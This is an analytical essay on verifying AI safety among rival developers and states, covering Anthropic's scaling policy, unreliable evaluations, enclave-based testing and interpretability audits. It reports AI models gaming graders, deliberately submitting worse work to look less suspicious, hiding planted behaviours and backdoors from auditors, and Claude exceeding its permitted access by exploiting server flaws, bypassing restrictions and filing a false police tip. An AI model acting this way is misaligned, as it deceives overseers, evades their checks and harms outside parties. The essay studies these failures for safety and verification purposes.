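All of this assumes that A knows how good B's safeguards are. A may have to rely mostly on B's own publications, which can leave things out, exaggerate a model's performance or use tests that A can't compare with its own. B may keep some of its safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them. Watching B's model in use may not show what B did before releasing it. Two companies can also reach the same level of safety by different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is only weak evidence that B is less safe. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

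A company that watches more rivals is more likely to wrongly judge that at least one of them has weaker safeguards than its own. Suppose it has five competitors, all as careful as itself, and a 10% chance of misjudging each one in this way. If the errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of making at least one. If it then lowers its own safeguards, the other companies really do have a competitor with weaker safeguards, and they can lower theirs without making any mistake.

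Open-weight models are easier to judge because anyone can test them, but their safeguards are also easy to remove. If Chinese open-weight models keep arriving about three months behind the best closed ones, an American company could soon point to a rival model without safeguards that matched almost any capability it had just reached. Its own safeguards against misuse would then last only a few months. But the comparison would not justify weaker protection against accidents among its own customers.

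### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Some critics of version 3.0 object more to Anthropic abandoning the old policy than to the new one. The post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* describes the company as giving up a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous, and asks how much it had benefited from people relying on that commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees presenting the RSP as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

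The post they were answering is by Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

Karnofsky is right that the exception was there, but in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, so readers of the policy had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic made the promise much weaker in October 2024 by widening the exception, although most of the protest came sixteen months later. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding. They were unhappy at first that the company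 dropped the pause commitment, but came to prefer an honest statement of what it would do over a promise it was unlikely to keep.

### Should one company stop alone?

Whether Anthropic was right to give up the promise depends on what would happen if it stopped development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei fears that a halt would let authoritarian states take the lead. He also argues that a careful company at the frontier leads others to improve, because they copy its methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety.

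Suppose Anthropic's own work adds 2 points of risk, and its rivals would add 10 if it stopped. Anthropic should continue if its research and example reduce the rivals' risk to 7, for a total of 9, but stop if they reduce it only to 9, for a total of 11. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic reduces its rivals' risk. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which would increase the risk, and writes that the company would keep some influence if it were not in the lead.

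Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments to deal with the collective action problem. A report admitting to unacceptable risk would attract much less attention if the company carried on. They also thought that a company that blamed its choices on the lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November 2026 partly address that criticism.

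By then both leading American companies had slowed down without waiting for others. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, and no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

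These delays show that a company can stop briefly on its own, and that investors won't necessarily punish it. They are weak evidence about longer stops, since both companies acknowledge that slowing down weakens their competitive position, and a company with a three-month lead can delay six weeks and still be ahead. The promise to pause had little to do with Anthropic's delay, which came nine months after the company dropped that promise. Anthropic stopped voluntarily and can resume whenever it chooses.

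### Could states make the same kind of promise?

Two governments could make the same kind of commitment. The United States and China might each promise to keep their companies below some level of AI capability as long as the other did the same. Such promises suit a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could rely on the other to do so.

Rival governments would have to choose a default for when they lack strong evidence about each other's behavior, as Anthropic did. If each waited for strong evidence of the other's restraint before holding back, neither would start. They could instead both hold back until they had strong evidence of cheating, but a secret cheater would gain ground until it was caught. Short, renewable commitments would limit that loss. A state with a three-month lead could halt for one month and renew the halt only if it saw evidence that its rival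 had halted too. If the rival cheated, the state would lose about a month of its lead.

A foreign government would also have to be able to check the condition. Anthropic's threshold for automated research would be a bad choice, since experts with access to the company's private data could not agree on whether the company had crossed it. The size of a training run is a cruder measure of danger, but an inspector would have a better chance of verifying it.

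A government would want more warning of a change than Anthropic has to give. The company's board can amend the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and Anthropic need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. States could agree on a longer notice period, although no higher authority would enforce it. Companies face legal penalties at home for misleading investors, so their statements to investors carry some weight. Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. China and the United States have no comparable legal reason to tell each other the truth.

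States would have less reason than companies to copy the clauses that allow a developer to lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If the United States relaxed its protections against accidents because China's were weaker, most of the additional victims would probably be American companies' own users. A government that wanted such a clause could limit it to safeguards against attackers who can already get an equally capable, less protected model elsewhere.

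## Evaluations when the rival does not believe the results

A promise to stop at a capability threshold requires a test of whether a model has reached it. A developer can use an evaluation to learn about its own model, and rivalry barely affects this use because it works whether or not anyone else believes the result. The developer can also publish the result to reassure others, for instance that a new model could not help terrorists build a weapon, but rivalry makes most of this reassurance ineffective.

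A developer can rely on its own evaluations more than a rival can because it has the weights, knows how it trained them and can repeat any test it doubts. When Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with an unfiltered version, it learned how much hacking ability it had removed, and this would have been true even if every foreign government had dismissed the figures as invented. A rival government has only the published figures, which may be unreliable for several reasons.

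### From the test to the published score

The tested model may not be the one in use, sometimes deliberately and for good reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that developers normally run hacking tests without the safeguards that protect their released models. This is the right way to measure ability, since someone who stole the model could remove the safeguards, but the score then applies to a system no customer uses.

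The public version of a model can also have hidden limits. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic covertly limited how far customers could use its new model for AI research, then reversed the policy in June after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". While the limits applied, an outsider testing the public version could have underestimated the model's ability in AI research, the field that matters most for a race. Anthropic probably wasn't thinking about foreign governments, but a foreign government could have made the same mistake.

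The tester may also not have drawn out the model's full ability. A failed test shows only that the model failed with those instructions, tools and number of attempts. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 10% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding. After a joint exercise in testing AI agents, the British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, repeated a finding from earlier rounds that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Models can also look more capable than they are because they cheat on tests of agents, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, has described.

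Developers can also keep bad results to themselves. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, which found that one leading developer had privately tested 27 variants of a model and published the top scorer. A developer that wanted to look harmless could likewise run several variants through a weapons test and publish the lowest score.

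### Models that behave well for the grader

Even an honest developer that tests the right model thoroughly and publishes everything can mislead its rivals, because the model may behave differently when it is being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measured this in versions of OpenAI's o3. A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers in training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that optimizes for a good grade behaves identically to one that pursues what its developers intended, so ordinary tests cannot tell them apart.

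The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers repeated this procedure for two versions of o3, one from early in its reinforcement learning and one from late in the same run.

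| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on its estimate of the grader's preference. This suggests that the kind of training that makes models more capable can also make their good behaviour depend on who is grading. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't show how often a released model would behave this way. A version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests also shifted further towards the grader's preference than the ordinary version did, by an average of 86 percentage points against 33.

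Some models detect that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote its code the way the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

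A government could try to produce such behaviour on purpose to deceive its rivals. The late version of o3 looked fairly honest after reading invented documents about what graders like, and a state could give its model similar documents before an inspection.

### Why a state might understate or exaggerate

A state has reasons to look weaker than it is. A rival that thinks it is comfortably ahead may slow down, as Anthropic has promised to do. A state that seems close to superintelligence may provoke sabotage or tighter export controls. If its model can break into a rival's computers, publishing that result would warn the rival to fix the vulnerabilities.

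Developers and states also have reasons to look stronger than they are. High scores attract customers, investors and researchers. They may persuade a rival that an attack would come too late, or that the race is already lost. So a rival that suspects a published figure is false doesn't know whether to adjust it up or down.

A calculation shows how quickly suspicion reduces the value of a test result. Suppose a government believes there is a 40% chance that its rival's new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The rival uses a test that clears 95% of harmless models and 20% of dangerous ones, then announces that the model has passed.

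| What the rival does with its results | Chance that the model is dangerous, after the announcement |
|---|---|
| Always publishes the truth | 12% |
| Reports half of all failures as passes | 29% |
| Tests five variants and announces a pass if any of them passes | 31% |
| Announces a pass whatever happens | 40% |

In the third row, the rival never lies directly. (The figure assumes that the five variants are equally dangerous and that which of them pass the test is purely a matter of chance.) Simply staying silent about failures would do less harm, since an announced pass would still mean what it seemed to mean and silence would be a warning. But the warning would be weak, because a developer may be silent for many innocent reasons, such as protecting its methods.

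### Weapons tests that nobody can publish

The results a rival most wants to check are often the hardest to explain to it. A good test of weapons knowledge concentrates on the steps that stop amateurs, and a list of those steps with correct answers would be a partial guide to building the weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear skills can leak sensitive national security information to the other side. Cyber tests have a similar problem. To estimate how much damage an AI could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers would need to know where the grid is vulnerable. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations than on verification research.

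Evaluators also hide their questions to stop developers from training on them, whether deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. A developer could hide a dangerous skill by training its model to fail only the known questions. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its blackmail test, the measured rate of blackmail fell but behaviour elsewhere did not improve.

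Secret questions keep a test useful to the evaluator but make the score nearly meaningless to a rival. If Washington announces that a model answered 30% of a secret set of biology questions, Beijing can't tell whether the questions exist, whether they were hard, or whether they covered the steps that matter.

### How long an open company took to report

Anthropic's disclosures in autumn 2026 show how slowly bad results can emerge even when no rival state is involved. In July the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to recall somebody "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic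 had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the event. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and called the delay "unacceptable".

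Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides submitting sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

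An earlier set of incidents shows why disclosure takes so long. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the model it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The search missed some relevant records. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic came across these records and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software had flagged for signs of internet access and found nothing else as serious.

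Even though Anthropic was publishing voluntarily, it took 81 days in one case and about seven months in another. In a race where the best Chinese open-weight model is 93 days behind, news that old could arrive too late to affect the rival's next decision. If two states agreed to report incidents within 30 days, they would also have trouble telling a cheat from an honest party that had not yet noticed an incident. For example, a foreign government that read Anthropic's July report would have counted three incidents. That number was wrong, but Anthropic would have given it in good faith.

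### Testing a rival's open-weight models

A state needs nobody's permission to test a model that its rival has released with open weights. It can download the weights, run them on its own computers, try to remove the safeguards and keep its questions secret. CAISI, which belongs to the US standards agency NIST, has been doing this with Chinese models since 2025. (Recent NIST notices call the centre CAISSI, in line with the administration's preference for the term "super intelligence".)

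CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, 22 days after the model's release on 16 June. The centre combined its own tests with the developer's reported results, and compared the model with earlier American and Chinese ones. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from school testing, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, based on which models solve which tasks. On CAISI's scale, every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of a group of equally hard tasks, a model 200 points higher should solve about 76% of them, and one 400 points higher about 91%.

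GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison. It seemed to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI points out that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around the safeguards.

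The centre's other published assessments of Chinese models give a rough record of the gap.

| Model | When CAISI tested it | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models of the time | 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
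| GLM-5.2 | June and July 2026 | Matched an American model six months older |

The eight-month figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It is much longer than Raschka's 93 days, but it concerns an older model and different tests.

CAISI is not a neutral judge, since it sits within the Commerce Department and its 2025 assessment of DeepSeek covered cost, market share and censorship as well as security. But a Chinese or Singaporean laboratory can download the same weights and repeat every test whose questions are public. CAISI's findings about Chinese open-weight models are therefore much easier to check than an American company's claims about a closed model.

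Chinese institutes can test American models in the same way only when the weights are open, as with Amazon's Ergo or gpt-oss-120b. The strongest American models run on their owners' servers. A Chinese tester that got access as a customer would show its questions to the company, would not know which version had answered, and could lose the account at any time. China therefore reveals more to American testers than it can learn in return, though it chose this by letting its companies publish their weights.

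Even with open weights, a state sees only what its rival decides to release, and only after a delay. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so foreign governments could not examine the model independently until then. A developer may also have more capable models than the ones it releases. Outsiders can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, but not the unfiltered version, which was better at hacking. Military models and those that companies use only internally may never be released. A government can get access to some unreleased models at home, and CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test theirs before deployment. But those agreements depend on the consent of American companies, and a foreign rival has no reason to consent to similar tests.

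### A test in a sealed computer

To evaluate a closed model, somebody has usually had to expose a secret. Either the evaluator sends its questions to the developer, or the developer hands over its weights. Confidential testing is meant to avoid both. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted even from the company that owns the machine. Between rival states, a test might go as follows:

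1. The developer makes a hash commitment to the model's weights and gives it to the evaluator.
2. One side starts an enclave. The chip signs a hash of all the software running inside, and both sides check it before they send anything.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted test. Software in the enclave checks that the weights match the commitment.
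4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run. It may black out secret parts of its own code, as long as the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the score to both sides and shuts down, which destroys the keys to everything in its memory.

The commitment to the weights is an addition to the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe. Rival states would need it because the developer could otherwise submit one model for evaluation and use another.

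The chip's signature lets each side trust a computer it can't see inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive its signing key, and publishes a certificate so anyone can check that a signature is genuine. The evaluator includes a fresh random number in its request, so the other side can't replay an old reply. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to the same file, either side can build its own copy and check that the hashes match.

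Releasing only the score protects the weights very well, because a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, even a test designed to leak them through its scores would need more than three trillion runs.

### What the prototypes have shown

The first trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic and the British institute. It used only public material, the old model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a more serious trial in August 2026. Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on its own cloud service. AVERI, an American institute for AI verification, tested the model with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers.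 The prompts came from the standards group MLCommons, which had never shown them to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

Keeping the data encrypted should add less than 5% to the computing required. Negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code took the most time, and would presumably take even longer between two foreign ministries.

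The pilot left much unproved, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge most of it. Gemini depends on some of Google's private code, which the team could not replace with open code in the time available, so AVERI had to accept software it could not fully inspect. Outsiders could not reproduce every part of the system exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The model also fit on a single Nvidia chip, whereas the largest models would need many enclaves working together.

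AVERI could accept these gaps because it had no strong reason to think Google would cheat. The method assumes that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer will not conspire against the user. In the pilot both were American, and Google also owned the model. A Chinese evaluator would have to assume that companies under American law would resist a request from Washington. Whether rivals can trust any chip at all is a problem for hardware verification. AVERI's staff also read and graded the model's answers, rather than receiving only a score. A rival state that could read thousands of answers might use them to train its own model. Automatic grading inside the enclave would prevent that, but then nobody would notice if the model had misunderstood the questions or cheated.

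CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluation, so the American government sees at least some promise in the method. Improved versions would still address only some of the reasons a score can fail to establish the facts about a model.

| Gap | What a sealed test would do about it |
|---|---|
| The tested model is not the one in use | Prove which weights took the test, but not which weights run elsewhere |
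| The tester did not draw out its full ability | Let the rival write the test, but usually not retrain the model or try new methods for weeks |
| The developer withholds bad results | Give both sides the score at once, if they agreed in advance which runs would count |
| The model behaves differently when tested | Nothing |

To close the first gap, a rival would have to check what the developer's other computers are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an agreement needs inspectors to do four things: verify evaluation results, confirm that the declared models and their outputs came from where the state says they did, account for the use of known data centres, and look for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues add that a verified score below an agreed limit doesn't show that the limit is set at the right level.

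The last gap would remain even if both states fully trusted the enclave. If a model like the late version of o3 believed that graders rewarded honesty, it would mostly keep its promises inside the enclave. Both governments would then receive a genuine score but learn little from it about what the model would do when nobody was grading it.

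## Interpretability audits and outside inspection of a model

An interpretability audit may catch a model that behaves well only when it is being tested, because the auditor examines the model's internal computations as well as its outputs. But an auditor needs far more access to the model than an evaluator does, and rival states have good reasons to refuse that access.

### What an auditor does

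An auditor ideally starts with the model's weights, its activations and the developer's training records. The weights let the auditor run the model freely and alter it. The activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a particular text, may reveal that it has detected something that is absent from its output. The training records show which behaviour the training rewarded, so they can help explain where a particular behaviour came from.

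The work usually goes roughly like this:

1. The auditor talks to the model in many roles and situations and notes anything odd. Researchers call this black-box work because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.
2. The auditor feeds the model chosen texts, records the activations and uses other software to translate them into words. This is white-box work.
3. The auditor forms a guess, such as that certain parts of the model make it favour one country, and tests it by switching those parts off to see whether the favouritism stops.
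4. If an earlier version of the model is available, the auditor compares the two to see what later training changed.

The finding is a specific claim with evidence, for example that the model gives worse advice to critics of a certain government.

### An audit exercise with known answers

Nobody knows for certain what is hidden in a real model, so researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty.

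The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. Some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Direct questions often revealed the behaviour, so the researchers then trained the models not to disclose it, using either a milder or a tougher method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of training them and the two methods of preventing disclosure gave 56 models.

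The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool set-ups. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
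|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper AI writes many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper AI gets the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper AI writes the openings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed even with the right evidence available, because it used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not form a guess from it.

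Success depended at least as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on the tool. Audits with the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on demonstrations, and the benefit largely disappeared after the tougher secrecy training.

A model newer than Haiku 4.5 might investigate better, but a newer target might also hide better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also warns that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise on their own in training.

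### What audits can show in late 2026

An audit can often find a behaviour that somebody has trained into a model, and it can help explain known misconduct, but it cannot prove that a model has no dangerous goals.

Researchers disagree about how soon that might change. Much of the dispute concerns neurons, the small units inside a model. Each neuron computes a number from the text so far, multiplies a fixed pattern by that number, and adds the result to the model's internal state. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so most researchers gave up on reading them individually and trained second models to separate those things.

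In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the American interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the Chinese open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

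Anthropic published supporting evidence in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes. One neuron in a small Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

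Even if most neurons are readable, an auditor must read a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to stay almost the same. The smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 could not be explained, as in Cammarata's sample, more than 8,000 would be unexplained for every token. All this work used open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the methods work on closed models with unpublished designs.

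In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of their test models had backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. They also studied "unlearning" methods, which train a finished model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An inspector who could see only the model's answers might therefore accept a claim of removal that an inspector with the weights could disprove.

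Two of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why Claude broke into other organisations' systems.

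Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, so good behaviour in the situations an auditor tests is weak evidence of good behaviour in others.

Lindsey also worries that a model's output will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which could make the black-box tools that did best in AuditBench less effective. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted racial, gender and age biases in medical models, found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). White-box tools may have to improve considerably to keep audits as effective as they are now.

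### What would count as a pass

Under the simplest rule, a model would pass if the auditor found nothing within an agreed time. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and suppose auditors never accuse a clean model. The next table uses AuditBench's success rates to show how much a clean result should lower the government's estimate.

| Auditor's chance of finding a real loyalty | Chance that the model has one, after a clean result |
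|---|---|
| 35.5% (chat only) | 14% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 10% |
| 86.6% (best tool, easiest models) | 3% |

A state that hid a loyalty on purpose would not choose the easiest method to detect, so the last row is probably too optimistic.

Repeating an audit helps less than its overall success rate suggests, because some hidden behaviours are harder to find than others. Ten chat-only audits would miss only about 1% of hidden behaviours if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success. But in AuditBench, the chat-only agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in only 17. With records from the automated behavioural audit, it found the deference in 41 runs but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. Using several different tools should therefore catch more than using one tool many times.

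False alarms are also a problem. Every AuditBench model had a hidden behavior to find, and the agent had to make ten guesses whatever it saw. It would presumably have made ten guesses about a clean model too, and in a real audit nobody could look up which of them, if any, were true.

A stricter rule would test the auditor first. Someone would plant faults in copies of the model and mix those copies with the real one. A clean result would count only if the auditor had found, say, nine out of ten planted faults. A clean result would then lower the 20% suspicion to about 2%, provided that the planted faults were as hard to find as a real one, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

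### Who does the auditing

The same audit is worth more or less depending on who carries it out.

| | The developer | A reviewer in the same country | A rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | Complete | Whatever the company or the law allows | None without the developer's consent |
| Reason to keep quiet about a fault | It might delay a release | The company might not hire the reviewer again | The state might prefer to exploit the fault |
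| Who would believe a clean result | Mainly the developer itself | The public at home, and perhaps allies | The rival's own government |

A developer's audit of its own model survives rivalry well, for the same reasons as alignment training and control.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has fairly detailed rules for outside review. The company must get an external review when one of its regular risk reports covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version of that report omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic has announced that it met that threshold, but not through any released model alone, so it is somewhat debatable when the requirement begins.

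The reviewer gets an almost complete version of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic and people with close personal ties to its staff cannot do the review, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer may criticise the company and its redactions, but may not reveal confidential details such as the model's architecture or size.

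These are sensible protections against a friendly reviewer, but the rules guarantee access to a report about the model and do not mention its weights or activations. A reviewer could notice that Anthropic had drawn too strong a conclusion from its interpretability work, but would largely have to trust the underlying results.

More American companies will soon have outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a committee of the board. In December the companies agreed to hire by 31 December an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's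 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other deadlines and notes that none is for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to check. The deadlines also leave open whether auditors will see the inside of a model.

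A government can review models itself, as CAISI does when it tests American models before release. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If Americans doubt that CAISI is independent, Beijing is unlikely to accept its finding that an American model is safe.

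### Why a rival can neither get full access nor rely on it

A full audit by a rival state would give away nearly everything the developer wants to protect. An inspector could leave with the weights on an ordinary hard drive, which would hold even a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per parameter. The rival could also use the training records to help build its next model, and it would learn from the audit how to manipulate the audited model.

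The rival would also have mixed motives. If it found a way to make an American model leak its users' secrets, it might exploit the flaw instead of reporting it. It could also falsely claim to have found a hidden danger in order to discredit a competitor, and the developer would struggle to refute the claim without revealing more about the model.

The developer could train the model to conceal information from inspectors. AuditBench collected the prompts that had produced confessions, then trained each model on rewritten answers that revealed nothing. The models also confessed much less on prompts that were not in the training data. A state could likewise train its model against every auditing tool its rival was known to use.

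A hostile developer could also hide the behaviour behind a trigger, such as a random string of characters. Several of AuditBench's white-box tools read activations from 50 general prompts, and they might miss a behaviour that none of those prompts set off. Comparing the weights with those of an earlier version, as Shone and Dunlap did, might still expose the change. But the auditor would need a clean earlier version, and the developer could plant the behaviour from the start or supply a doctored one.

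### Ways to audit without handing over the model

Auditing open weights is the easiest option and already common. Cammarata's team at Goodfire, for example, has examined Qwen and reports similar results for Kimi K3. But such auditors usually lack the training records, and a state would be unlikely to publish a model whose hidden behaviour it considered valuable.

For closed models, the auditor could work inside a sealed facility and take out only an agreed finding. If the only permitted answers were the name of one of 14 forbidden behaviours or "none found", each audit would release less than four bits of information. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly over each other's territory, is a partial precedent. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only agreed sensors with a set resolution. A developer could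 likewise inspect the auditor's tools before the auditor uses them on the model.

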